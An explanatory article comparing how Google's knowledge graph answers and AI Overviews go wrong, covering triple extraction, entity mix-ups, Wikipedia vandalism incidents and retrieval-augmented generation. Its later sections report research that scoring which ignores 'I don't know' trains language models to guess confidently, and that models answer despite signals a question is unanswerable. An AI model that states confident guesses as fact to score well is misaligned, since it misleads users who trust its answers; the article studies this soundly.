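# Factual errors in generated search answers compared with knowledge graph answers

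## Two ways a search engine answers a question directly

Web search engines used to return a list of pages and leave the reader to find the answer in them. The large engines now answer many questions on the results page itself, mainly in two ways. An engine can give a graph answer, which it looks up in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between people, places and things. Or it can give a generated answer, which a language model writes, usually from web pages the engine has just found. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Both kinds of answer can be wrong, but for different reasons. Most of the examples come from Google, which shows both on the same results page.

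### Entities, triples and the graph

An entity is a distinct person, place, organisation or thing. In a knowledge graph, each entity has its own identifier, separate from its name, because names are ambiguous. Google's *Introducing the Knowledge Graph*, the company's launch announcement of May 2012, used the example of the query "taj mahal", which could mean a monument, a musician or a casino in Atlantic City. An engine that matches keywords looks only for the two words. A knowledge graph holds several entities with the same label, and the engine has to pick one.

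A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple, made of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). *Domain-specific Knowledge Graphs*, a 2020 survey, gives the example of a triple that links Tim Berners-Lee to the World Wide Web through the relation "has invented". Together, the triples form a graph in the mathematical sense, with entities as the nodes and relations as labelled edges between them. Warsaw is also an entity with its own triples, so a program can go from Curie to Warsaw and from Warsaw to Poland. In its announcement, Google linked Curie in the same way to her husband and her two children.

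Definitions of a knowledge graph vary. *Uncertainty Management in the Construction of Knowledge Graphs* (2024) adopts a common one, "a graph of data intended to accumulate and convey knowledge of the real world". This definition is loose, and *Knowledge Graphs* (2020), a broad survey of the field, points out that defining a knowledge graph by nodes and edges alone hardly distinguishes it from any other graph database. The survey also reports four stricter criteria from the researcher Heiko Paulheim: the graph mainly describes real-world entities and how they relate, it has a schema (a list of the possible classes and relations), it allows links between arbitrary entities, and it covers many topics. An ordinary relational database doesn't meet the third criterion, because its tables fix in advance what may connect to what. Geonames, a database of places, doesn't meet the fourth. Google's graph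 does, since it includes films, buildings, sports teams and celestial objects.

### One question by two routes

To answer the question "Where was Marie Curie born?", the engine first works out which entity the name refers to and which relation the question asks about. This turns the question into a triple with a gap, (Marie Curie, born in, ?). The engine then searches the graph for a matching triple and prints its object, "Warsaw". These are the general steps, since Google does not document the inner workings of its graph.

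The engine retrieves the answer from the database instead of composing it, and the stored answer stays the same until a person or a program changes the triple. If the displayed answer is wrong, either the stored fact is wrong or the engine matched the question to the wrong entity or relation. Stored facts can be wrong because graphs take them from web pages, licensed databases and other sources, any of which can contain errors. If no triple fits the question, the lookup returns nothing.

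Producing a generated answer takes more steps, in a process researchers call retrieval-augmented generation. The engine searches for pages that look relevant and adds passages from them to the model's input, along with the question. The model then produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the engine attaches links to pages. The retrieved text matters because a language model has no table of facts. According to *Large Language Models, Knowledge Graphs and Search Engines* (Hogan, Vrandečić and colleagues, 2025), it has statistical patterns from its training text, encoded in billions of numerical parameters. With a biography of Curie in its input, the model can restate her birthplace from the page and depends less on those patterns.

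The generated answer is still a newly written text. It may combine material from several pages, and it often adds facts the question didn't ask for, such as that Warsaw then belonged to the Russian Empire or that Curie later studied in Paris. These additions are part of what makes generated answers useful, but each is another claim that can be false.

### What appears on the page

A knowledge graph answer may be a single short fact, such as the answer to "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?", an example from Google's help pages. The fact may also appear in a knowledge panel, a box of stored facts about one entity. Google says a panel typically has a title and short summary, a longer description, pictures, links to official sites, and key facts such as when a notable person was born. The panel appears to the right of the results on a desktop screen, but phones lack the room for this, so Google may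 split it into several panels placed among the results.

Google's ordinary results page shows a generated answer, called an AI Overview, above the other results. It is written in prose and links to supporting pages. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns that these answers "can and will make mistakes". It describes them, like knowledge panels, as a core feature that users cannot turn off, though applying a "Web" filter after a search reduces the page to plain links. In August 2026, Google began adding custom layouts and interactive tools to AI Overviews, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Expands Generative UI Beyond AI Mode Into AI Overviews*. Schoon (2026) reported the same month, in *Google is making AI Overviews even bigger on some search queries*, that Google had enlarged some of them.

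A featured snippet is easy to confuse with either kind of answer. It is a short passage from one website that Google's systems select as an answer to the question and show in a box near the top of the page. Google introduced the format in January 2014. The passage has not been reduced to triples or rewritten by a model, so an error in a snippet comes either from the page or from the choice of passage. Google's own account includes an example of a bad choice. For the query "How did the Romans tell time at night", the box used to suggest sundials. The passage correctly explained how Romans told the time in general, and the page went on to explain that they used water clocks at night.

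Graph answers and generated answers are less separate than they look on the results page. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), AI Overviews use a customised version of Gemini, the company's language model, "in tandem with" its ranking systems and its Knowledge Graph. AI Mode, a conversational form of search that Google was then testing, draws on facts from the graph among other live sources. Part of its training rewards the model for accurate statements and encourages it to fetch supporting facts from sources such as the graph. Google gives no figure for how many generated answers contain a graph fact, but some must, so a wrong triple can turn up in a generated answer too. Any comparison of the two on Google's results page is therefore between products that share some of their material.

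### Dates and scale

Google's graph held more than 500 million entities and more than 3.5 billion facts when it launched in May 2012 for English-language users in the United States. By May 2020, Google put it at over 500 billion facts about five billion entities. The average number of facts per entity had risen from roughly seven to roughly a hundred.

The 2020 figure is probably well out of date. Jason Barnard, who runs a consultancy that tracks the graph from outside, estimated in Search Engine Land's *Google's great clarity cleanup* (2025) that Google deleted over three billion entities, 6.26% of the total, in one week of June 2025. If so, the graph had held close to 50 billion. That estimate is reliable to an order of magnitude at most, because his numbers are inconsistent. He says about eight billion entities lost the generic label "thing", a fall of 15%, which would mean that more than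 50 billion had that label before, yet elsewhere he counts 13 billion.

AI Overviews are much younger and spread faster. In *Generative AI in Search*, Reid (2024), who heads Google's search business, announced their release to everyone in the United States on 14 May 2024, after a trial among volunteers. Reid expected them to reach over a billion people by the end of that year. In May 2026 the company's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported in *I/O 2026* that they had over 2.5 billion users a month, with another billion for AI Mode. Google had combined the two into one search experience by July, according to its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). Google also announced in *Just ask anything* that Gemini 3 was the new default model for AI Overviews worldwide, so error rates from 2024 describe an earlier version of the product.

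In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 queries from its public list of trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all the queries, 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. Someone who types "Where was Marie Curie born?" is thus probably much more likely to get a generated answer than someone who types "marie curie birthplace". Because the researchers used only trending searches and sent them all from one location in the United States, the share across all searches could be quite different.

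### True, supported, answered

It helps to ask separately whether an answer is true, whether its sources support it, and whether the system answered at all.

A factual error is a false statement, whatever its source contains. An unsupported claim is a statement that the cited sources do not back, whether or not it is true. Suppose a novelist, Ilse Varga, was born in Graz. Her publisher's website wrongly gives her birthplace as Vienna, and a newspaper interview with her covers her schooldays in Graz but nothing earlier. If a search engine answers "Varga was born in Graz" and links to the interview, the claim is true but unsupported, because the model guessed her birthplace from where she went to school. If the engine instead answers "Varga was born in Vienna" and links to the publisher's website, it makes a factual error, even though the source fully supports the answer.

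The two failures call for different checks. A reader who opens the interview will notice that the birthplace is missing, but one who opens the publisher's page will find Vienna there and have no reason to doubt the answer. Researchers can miss the same error. Xu and colleagues split the overviews they collected into 98,020 separate claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. This measures grounding, the degree to which sources support an answer. The Vienna answer would pass that test, so only someone who knows where Varga was born would catch the error.

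Graph answers can fail in the same two ways. The equivalent of a citation is provenance, the record of where a stored fact came from. A triple that gives Varga's birthplace as Vienna is false even if its provenance is the publisher's website. If the triple correctly gives Graz but has no recorded source, nobody can check it from the graph alone.

The word "hallucination" tends to blur the distinction between false and unsupported answers. Google uses it for inaccurate information that a model presents confidently. Hogan and colleagues use it for invented facts and events based on neither reality nor the underlying data. The Vienna answer is a hallucination by Google's definition but arguably not by theirs, so a hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows what the study counted.

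Abstention is giving no answer or saying that the answer is not known. Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers, correctly or not. A graph lookup abstains when no triple fits the question. Google also deliberately withholds AI Overviews from some searches. It says that they may not appear for breaking news, and that it tries not to show them for highly sensitive topics or for searches where the web has little good material.

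A false denial is easy to mistake for abstention. Hogan and colleagues show how three language models answered when asked which winners of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, were born in Latin America. The right answer is Manuel Blum, born in Venezuela. One model added a man who never won the award. Another added Silvio Micali and, in the same entry, gave his country of birth as Italy. The third replied that there were no such winners as of its last update. This is a factual error like the other two, because it makes a false claim about the winners, whereas "I don't know" would have made no claim about them. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well get this question right, but the distinction still matters for anyone who scores answers.

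Error rates are also hard to compare when coverage differs. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions about where people were born, a graph answers 60 and gets 3 wrong, while a language model with retrieved pages answers 98 and gets 8 wrong. The graph looks more reliable because 5% of its answers are wrong, compared with about 8% of the model's, but the model has given 90 right answers and the graph 57. The two rates also cover different questions. The 40 people missing from the graph are likely to be obscure, and a model is most likely to make mistakes about such people because the web has little information on them. On the 60 questions that both answered, the model might have made fewer mistakes than the graph or more, and the overall rates cannot show which.

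## How a knowledge graph gets its facts and where errors enter

A false triple such as (Ilse Varga, born in, Vienna) can get into a graph because the source is wrong, because a program misreads a correct source, or because the fact belongs to a different Ilse Varga. A correct triple can also go out of date or appear in the answer to a question about someone else. Because Google does not document how its graph works, most of what outsiders know about these errors comes from research papers, some by Google employees, and from incidents that became public.

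### Collecting facts

Google says it draws on hundreds of sources. Wikipedia is a common one. Google also mentions open databases without naming them, and Wikidata, a database of triples that volunteers edit, is probably one of them. Google licenses data on music, television, sports, share prices and the weather, and it works with medical providers on its health panels. Website owners can add code to their pages to supply facts such as the date of an event. According to Google's *About knowledge panels*, people who appear in the graph can suggest edits to their own panels, and the panels update automatically as information on the web changes.

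The word "curated", often used for such a graph, is only partly accurate. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) uses it only for databases in which a closed group of experts writes the triples by hand. Volunteers write them in collaborative databases such as Wikidata. In other projects, programs extract triples from partly structured text, such as the infobox of key facts beside a Wikipedia article, or from ordinary prose. Google's graph mixes several of these methods. Its health content comes close to curation in the strict sense, but a date of birth copied from Wikipedia may have gone from a volunteer to the results page without anyone at Google seeing it. *The Google Feature Magnifying Disinformation* (Kelley, 2019) reports an estimate by Google's chief executive that knowledge panels contained 70 billion facts in 2016, far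 too many for staff to check one by one.

An incident on 12 August 2026 showed the risk of automatic copying. At 09:47 UTC, someone edited the Wikipedia biography of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, to say that an assassin had killed him in Seattle that day. A volunteer reversed the edit at 10:29, according to the timeline in tbreak's *Google Search told the world Sam Altman had died*, but Google's knowledge panel for Altman showed 12 August as his date of death. A screenshot of the panel was circulating by 12:36, three minutes before another account briefly restored the false date on Wikipedia, so Google's systems had probably read the page, or a copy of it, during the 42 minutes when the first edit was live. *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead* (McNeal, 2026) reproduces a statement from Google that the date "was not a manual change"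 and that vandalism of public sources can affect what Search shows. After the vandalism, Wikipedia restricted who could edit the page, according to *Wikipedia editors save Sam Altman's life* (Kolbe, Bri and colleagues, 2026).

Vandalism on Wikipedia had caused earlier errors in Google's panels. Newsweek reported that in December 2023 the panel for the rapper Eminem gave a date and place of death after a prankster edited his Wikipedia entry. In 2018 the panel for the California Republican Party listed "Nazism" among the party's ideologies. Kelley quotes Google's explanation that both Wikipedia and Google have systems that routinely catch such vandalism, but that these had failed.

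Not every false death date comes from vandalism. A second AI executive's panel showed an error the day after the Altman case. Press reports blamed vandalism, but Onyx Digital's *The correction runs on a different clock* (2026) found no such edit in six months of the executive's article history. All of these incidents involve the open web rather than licensed feeds. Licensed data may well be cleaner, but its errors may also be reported less often, because a wrong football score attracts less attention than a false report of a death.

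### Extracting triples from text

A licensed database usually has separate columns for names and dates. To extract facts from prose, a program has to find the names, work out whom each "he" or "she" refers to, and decide whether the sentence expresses a relation the graph can store. *Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014) explains how a Google research project did this for 4,469 relations.

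Their method started from Freebase, then the largest open-source knowledge base. For the relation "married to", the program took couples from Freebase, such as Barack and Michelle Obama, and collected sentences that mentioned both partners. It recorded the wording and grammar that connected the two names and looked for the same patterns between other pairs of people. The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that estimates how likely each candidate triple is to be true. This approach doesn't require people to label sentences by hand, but the patterns it learns don't prove that a relation holds, because a sentence that names both Obamas may be about an election rally.

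In 2013 Google's panel gave the author Amy Wilentz's dates as 1927 to 1996, although she was alive. A distant cousin interested in genealogy had written her Wikipedia entry, which opened by naming her father, a well-known New Jersey judge, and giving his dates of birth and death. Wilentz concluded that Google had assigned her the dates because they followed her name. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2013) gives the same cause, along with her real date of birth, 1 September 1954. In most biographies, two dates after the opening name belong to the subject, so a rule that assumes this will usually work. The Wikipedia page was correct, and the error arose when a program turned it into triples.

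### Deciding which entity a name refers to

The next task is to match each name to an identifier in the graph, which researchers call entity resolution. Dong and colleagues give the example of a program that extracts the claim that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. The source may be a site full of false claims, but the program may also have confused him with his father, who had the same name. The second error, called entity conflation, attaches a true fact about one person to someone else.

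Photographs seem especially prone to being matched with the wrong person. In June 2021 Hristo Georgiev, an engineer in Zurich, learned from a former colleague that a Google search for his name showed his photo beside a description of a serial killer. The text came from a Wikipedia article about a Bulgarian of the same name who had murdered five people between 1974 and 1980, according to Android Authority's *Google turned a man into a serial killer* (2021). Georgiev noted in a blog post, quoted in Futurism's *Googling Serial Killers*, that the article contained no photo of him. The text did describe the killer, so the mistake lay in linking the killer's entry to a picture from somewhere else.

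Google never publicly explained the mix-up. Search Engine Journal suggested that an algorithm had matched the two men because they had the same name and both came from Bulgaria. If so, their country of origin, which normally helps tell people with the same name apart, made the false match look stronger.

Google did explain the cause of a similar error in 2019. The panel for the phrase "self-hating Jew" showed a photo of the comedian Sarah Silverman, and a spokesperson told Kelley that a news article had contained both the picture and the phrase. Appearing on the same page was apparently enough to connect them. The problem still existed in July 2024, when Faber (2024) reported in *Why does Google think I'm dead?* that his own photo had appeared beside the biography of a Cambridge physicist who had died 20 years earlier.

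Entity resolution can also wrongly split one person into two entities. Search Engine Roundtable's *The Same Person With Multiple Entities In Google Search* (2024) included a screenshot in which the marketer Neil Patel seemed to appear twice, with the same face and information, although the site could not reproduce the result itself. A split is less harmful than merging two people into one entity, but some facts may be stored under one identifier and missing from the other.

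### Merging sources and scoring each triple

Websites often disagree, even about simple facts. *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion*, by Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, gives the example of Tom Cruise's date of birth. When a program extracts two different dates, some of the websites may be wrong, or the program may have misread a page. Older methods for reconciling sources assumed that each source contained the value recorded for it, but Nickel and colleagues note that automatic extraction often breaks this assumption.

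Knowledge Vault gave every triple a probability of being true. It combined four extractors, one each for ordinary text, web page layout, tables, and labels that website owners had added to their pages. The extractors differed greatly in how many triples they found and how many of those reached a probability of 0.9, the researchers' threshold for a "confident fact".

| Extractor | Triples extracted | Triples at 0.9 or above | Share at 0.9 or above |
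|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 330 million | 7.1 million | 2% |
| Page layout | 1.2 billion | 94 million | 8% |
| Tables | 9.4 million | 0.59 million | 6% |
| Owners' labels | 140 million | 0.25 million | 0.2% |
| All four combined | 1.6 billion | 100 million | 6% |

To combine the extractors, the system calculated two numbers for each triple and extractor: the square root of the number of sources in which that extractor had found the triple, and the average confidence of those extractions. The square root reduces the influence of facts that thousands of sites repeat, such as Obama's birthplace. A separate classifier for each relation learned how much weight to give these numbers. The researchers then adjusted the classifiers' scores to match real probabilities, so that about 90% of triples with a score of 0.9 were true.

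Before using any web page, the system also estimated how plausible each triple was, based on patterns among the facts already in Freebase. This estimate is called a prior. One pattern was that people tend to go to the same college as their siblings, which was right 55% of the time. The prior can catch errors. For example, if the graph records that Obama was US president, a claim that he was born in Kenya becomes unlikely.

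The prior can also raise the probability of a weakly supported fact. The extractors gave a confidence of only 0.14 to the triple stating that the ice hockey player Barry Richter attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They had found two indirect statements, one about a scholarship and one mentioning his "former UW teammates". Freebase recorded that Richter was born and raised in Madison, and because people often study where they grew up, including the prior raised the probability to 0.61.

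The final system gave 324 million of its 1.6 billion triples a probability of at least 0.7, and 271 million a probability of at least 0.9. About a third of the 271 million were not yet in Freebase. The extractors alone had given only 100 million triples a probability of at least 0.9, so at least 171 million reached that threshold with the help of the prior.

If the probabilities were accurate, at most about 27 million of the 271 million confident triples were false. It is far from certain that they were accurate, because the researchers mostly tested the system against Freebase rather than real-world facts. They counted a triple as true if Freebase contained it, and as false if Freebase had only other values for the same subject and relation. Freebase often listed only the five or so leading actors in a film, so a correctly extracted supporting actor counted as an error, while a triple that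 repeated a mistake in Freebase counted as true.

The researchers also had people check a sample of triples. They measured how often the system ranked a randomly chosen true triple above a randomly chosen false one. The result was 0.959 when they used Freebase to decide which triples were true, and 0.869 when they used the human judgements. The system still separated true from false fairly well, but less well than the test against Freebase suggested.

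Copying between websites is another problem. Knowledge Vault counted each web domain once, so a single site could not inflate the total with repeated pages. But if ten online bookshops copied Varga's false birthplace from her publisher, it would still count 11 sources. Dong and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and planned to improve its detection of copying.

The system also scored each triple separately, so two different birthplaces for the same person could both receive a high probability. Its developers tried making the probabilities of all candidate birthplaces add up to one. This worked badly because Honolulu and Hawaii are both correct answers for Obama, so raising one's probability shouldn't lower the other's.

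Google's panels drew on the Knowledge Graph, not Knowledge Vault. Dong and colleagues list the Knowledge Graph separately, as a product of human curation and structured sources, whereas Knowledge Vault relied on extraction alone. In a talk on the project, *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion*, Dong (2014) put the accuracy that the Knowledge Graph required at 99%, so a probability of 0.9 would not have been enough. Google's public descriptions of the graph do not mention Knowledge Vault, and it is unclear how many of its triples reached the results page.

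### Facts that go out of date

A stored fact can become false when the world changes and nobody updates it. Dong and colleagues used Google's leadership as an example. Eric Schmidt was chief executive from 2001 to 2011, and Larry Page held the post when they wrote. Sundar Pichai holds it now, so a program that extracted triples from their paper today could record Page as the current chief executive, even though the paper was correct in 2014.

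Freebase could attach start and end dates to some facts, which recorded when they were true if someone supplied the dates. Knowledge Vault did not yet do this. Nickel and colleagues explain that this is difficult because it is often unclear from a text how long a fact will last, and the date of the page is a poor guide. For example, a job title on a page from 2014 may be out of date, while a birthplace on the same page will not be.

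A graph can also lag behind a source that has already changed. If the user who posted the Altman screenshot at 12:36 had only just taken it, the panel was still wrong two hours after Wikipedia had been corrected. Nobody outside Google knows how much longer the error lasted, because the company publishes no record of changes to its panels. Delays were longer in 2013, when experts told Wilentz that a change to a source might take from a couple of days to several months to reach Google's panel, depending on the size of the website. Faster updating removes old errors sooner but makes the system more likely to copy a page during the few minutes when it contains vandalism.

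### Matching the question and filling the panel

Even a graph full of correct triples can give the wrong answer if the engine picks the wrong entity for a query. Martin John Bryant, a technology consultant in Britain, shares his full name with the man who killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Australia. When Kelley wrote about him, a search for the name brought up a panel about the killer. The facts in the panel were true, and most people who searched the name were probably looking for the killer, but the panel was badly misleading for an employer looking up the consultant. Search Engine Roundtable's *Wikipedia Deletes World-Famous SEO From Site* (2026) describes a milder case, in which a search for the technology writer Barry Schwartz leads to a well-known psychologist.

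The engine then assembles the panel from parts that may come from different places. Altman's panel gave a date of death while its summary still described him as the "CEO of OpenAI". The vandal had rewritten the opening of the Wikipedia article in the past tense, so the date and the summary probably came from different versions of the page, or from different sources. Onyx Digital argues that Google should refuse to show a date of death beside a current job. That rule would have prevented this error, but it might also delay the news of a real death until the rest of the panel was updated.

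This stage also hides any uncertainty about a fact. For Obama's birthplace, Knowledge Vault could return several places with a probability for each. A panel normally shows only one place, so a reader cannot tell whether it scored 0.99 or 0.91.

### What a lookup can and cannot get wrong

A lookup cannot invent a fact, because it returns nothing when no triple fits the question. The schema can also block some nonsense. For example, it may require a person at both ends of the relation "married to", which would rule out a marriage between Marie Curie and Warsaw. But it cannot catch an error that confuses Vienna with Graz as a novelist's birthplace, because both are cities.

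This protection applies to the lookup, but the process that fills the graph may still involve guessing. Knowledge Vault's prior could assign a probability to a triple that no web page supported. The triple for Richter's college had a probability of 0.61, short of the 0.9 threshold, but a database with a threshold below 0.61 would have stored it. A lookup would then have returned an educated guess in the same form as a recorded fact.

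Combining true triples can also produce a false answer. Nickel and colleagues give the example of Leonard Nimoy and Spock. A graph might have one triple linking Nimoy to Spock, the character he played, and another linking Spock to a particular *Star Trek* film. Both can be true even if a different actor played Spock in that film, but a program that joins them will wrongly return Nimoy as a member of its cast. The usual remedy is to create an extra entity for each film role and link it to the actor, the character and the film.

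Gaps in the graph can mislead too. In October 2013, 71% of the people in Freebase had no recorded place of birth and 75% had no nationality. A program that lists everyone born in Graz will leave out anyone born there whose birthplace is missing, and nothing in the list will show that it is incomplete. If the program treats a missing triple as false, it will also report that those people were not born in Graz. Nickel and colleagues recommend treating a missing triple as unknown.

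Some of the text in knowledge panels is generated rather than looked up. Wikify found in *CONFIRMED* that Google had begun using AI to write the summaries in celebrities' panels, where it had previously quoted Wikipedia. The summary for the actress Patricia Arquette cited Wikipedia, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and a profile that ChatGPT had written for a website called ThisResumeDoesNotExist. The summary praised her "versatility and powerful performances", and Wikify traced this flattering tone to the ChatGPT profile.

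## How a generated answer is written and where errors enter

A graph lookup either finds a triple or returns nothing. A generated answer goes through more stages, and an error can enter at any of them. The engine decides whether to answer, rewrites the query, fetches pages and picks passages from them. A model then writes the text, and the engine attaches links. Google has outlined the process, and an antitrust case against the company revealed more detail, but outsiders still have to infer much of it from the answers.

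### From query to cited answer

Google says it shows an AI Overview when the overview would add something to the ordinary results and its systems have "high confidence" in the overview's quality. Xu and colleagues note that Google does not publish the criteria or thresholds for this decision, so they could study it only by sending queries and recording which ones produced an overview.

The model also writes extra queries, a technique called query fan-out. In a guide for website owners, Google gives the example of someone who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model might add searches for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. These searches find pages that the original wording would miss, but they also commit the engine to a particular reading of the question, which may be wrong.

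Ordinary search rewrites queries too. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), notes that became an exhibit in the antitrust case, describes how the system expanded "umass" to "University of Massachusetts" in the query "james allan umass" and allowed for "Allan" being spelled "Allen". Allowing for other spellings helps people who misspell a name, but it can also let in pages about somebody else.

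Google's guide says that its core ranking systems then retrieve pages from the Search index. The court's ruling complicates this slightly, because the judge found that Google supplies its Gemini models with web results through a tool called FastSearch (Search Engine Journal reproduces the passage). FastSearch is quicker than full Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are lower quality. It relies on a set of signals called RankEmbed, which, according to the Nayak notes, represents the query and each page as points in a mathematical space and ranks pages by how close they are to the query. RankEmbed works well for common queries but can do poorly on rare ones, where the model's own memory is probably weakest too.

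According to the notes, the Gemini app and Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, use FastSearch. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Google has not confirmed that AI Mode does. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the web domains cited in AI Overviews were missing from the first page of ordinary results for the same query. A separate retrieval tool such as FastSearch would explain this, but so would query fan-out, since every extra search has its own first page.

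Much less is public about how the engine chooses passages. Google's guide says only that its systems "review the specific information" in the retrieved pages, and does not explain how long the passages are or what happens when two pages disagree. The choice matters because the model cannot use a sentence it never receives. The featured snippet about Roman timekeeping went wrong because it showed the passage about sundials without the later one about water clocks.

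To write the answer, the model then takes the question and the passages as input and calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A retrieved page that gives Marie Curie's birthplace makes "Warsaw" much more probable, but it does not rule out other cities, and this step does not check whether the sentence is true.

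Finally, the reader sees links to pages that Google says support the answer. In an earlier guide, Google says that its models identify more supporting pages "while responses are being generated". Some links may therefore lead to pages the system matched to a sentence, rather than the pages the sentence came from.

### What the model remembers

When the passages do not contain the answer, the model may fall back on what it learned in training. In the antitrust case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) drew on expert testimony to describe the weaknesses of this memory. A model cannot give a factual answer about something absent from its training data. It is reasonably accurate on facts that appear often in that data, but less so on lesser-known ones. It can also lose information it once had, because training does not store text exactly.

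Training data also ends at some date. The court gives the example of a model whose data ends in October 2024 and that would have no information about Taylor Swift's engagement in 2025. Retraining takes weeks or months, so a model without search will always lack the latest news.

A model often guesses when it lacks a fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

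### Facts seen only once

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, offer a statistical explanation for such guesses. It begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. This produces a base model, whose behaviour developers later adjust in post-training.

The argument links writing true statements to recognising them. A base model can serve as a judge of statements if one accepts everything to which it gives a probability above a certain threshold. If this judge often confuses true statements with false ones, the model must also write false ones. The researchers prove that

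error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

The misjudgement rate comes from a test in which half the statements are true and half are random errors. A question about a birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio of valid to wrong answers is only about half a percent. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, meaning how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. Because birthdays follow no pattern, a judge can do little better than chance on dates for people it has never come across. Its misjudgement rate is then close to 50%, and a model that always names a date for such people will be wrong nearly every time.

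To estimate how many questions concern people missing from the training text, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose a training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the text's only mention of that person's birthday. About a fifth of further questions from the same source will then be about people missing from the text, and a calibrated base model will get about a fifth of its answers wrong. With the theorem's corrections for lucky guesses and sample size, the lower bound in this example is about 18%, minus any miscalibration. The model is unlikely to get Einstein's birthday wrong, because so many pages mention it.

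Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version of this bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The newer version also covers questions and the option of answering "I don't know". Both assume training text without mistakes, and because real text contains many, the researchers expect actual error rates to be higher.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it is likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to because developers tune models to do well on tests that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On these tests, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining always earns zero, so abstaining is never the best choice.

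Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 right and 36 wrong. If the score counts only correct answers, the second model ranks higher, 64 to 60, despite its 36 false statements.

The researchers propose that each test question state a confidence threshold *t* and that a wrong answer lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *t*. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 2.6. The same two models would score as follows.

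| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 75% | 3 | 60 | −44 |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | −260 |

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide suggested that a fair answer containing a false claim might score higher than "I don't know". They think new tests for hallucinations will not help much while the main tests still reward guessing.

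### How far the argument goes

The work did not test search engines, and Vempala called it "entirely theoretical" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the paper. The lower bound applies to calibrated base models, but the models in search products have been through post-training, which can change their calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results showing that GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, gave probabilities on multiple-choice questions that matched its accuracy closely before post-training and less closely afterwards. The error rate of AI Overviews therefore has to be measured and can't be derived from the bound.

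It also concerns facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. A novelist's birthplace is a less clear case, since her name, language and schooling all narrow it down. A model may guess facts like the birthplace correctly fairly often, which makes its wrong guesses harder to notice.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives test scoring a smaller role than Kalai and colleagues do. It attributes a baseline of hallucination to flawed data and the limits of the models themselves, which test scoring then amplifies. It also attributes some hallucination to training on human preferences, which can reward a confident tone whether or not the answer is right. The two accounts differ mostly in emphasis, because Kalai and colleagues also trace the first errors to pretraining.

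There is some evidence that models guess even when they have the information they need to abstain. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers compared each model's strongest tendency to start an answer with its strongest tendency to start a phrase such as "I don't know", just before it wrote its first token. On average, this comparison favored answering more for a random answerable question than for a random unanswerable one 81% of the time, so the models had a usable signal of which questions were answerable. Yet the tendency to answer was still the stronger one on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models. Some components of the models built up a preference for answering in the earlier layers, and others reduced it in the later layers, often by too little.

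Two of the three question sets in this study gave the models a text that did not contain the answer, as can happen when a search finds the wrong pages. The result fits the idea that training has taught models to answer, but the researchers did not test what caused this tendency. The models are also probably far smaller than those behind a major search engine.

Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, argues that AI companies have no economic incentive to fix hallucinations (Tangermann, *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*). This argument seems stronger for chatbots than for search engines, because a chatbot that keeps declining to answer has little else to offer, while a search engine can still show its list of links.

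### Errors that survive retrieval

Search results reduce the need to guess, and the district court found that they make models more accurate. Google said in *AI Overviews*, a May 2024 post, that its overviews generally don't "hallucinate" as other products might. It attributed most mistakes to misread queries, misread language on web pages, or a shortage of good pages. Kalai and colleagues caution that a model that has learned to guess may still do so when a search finds nothing convincing.

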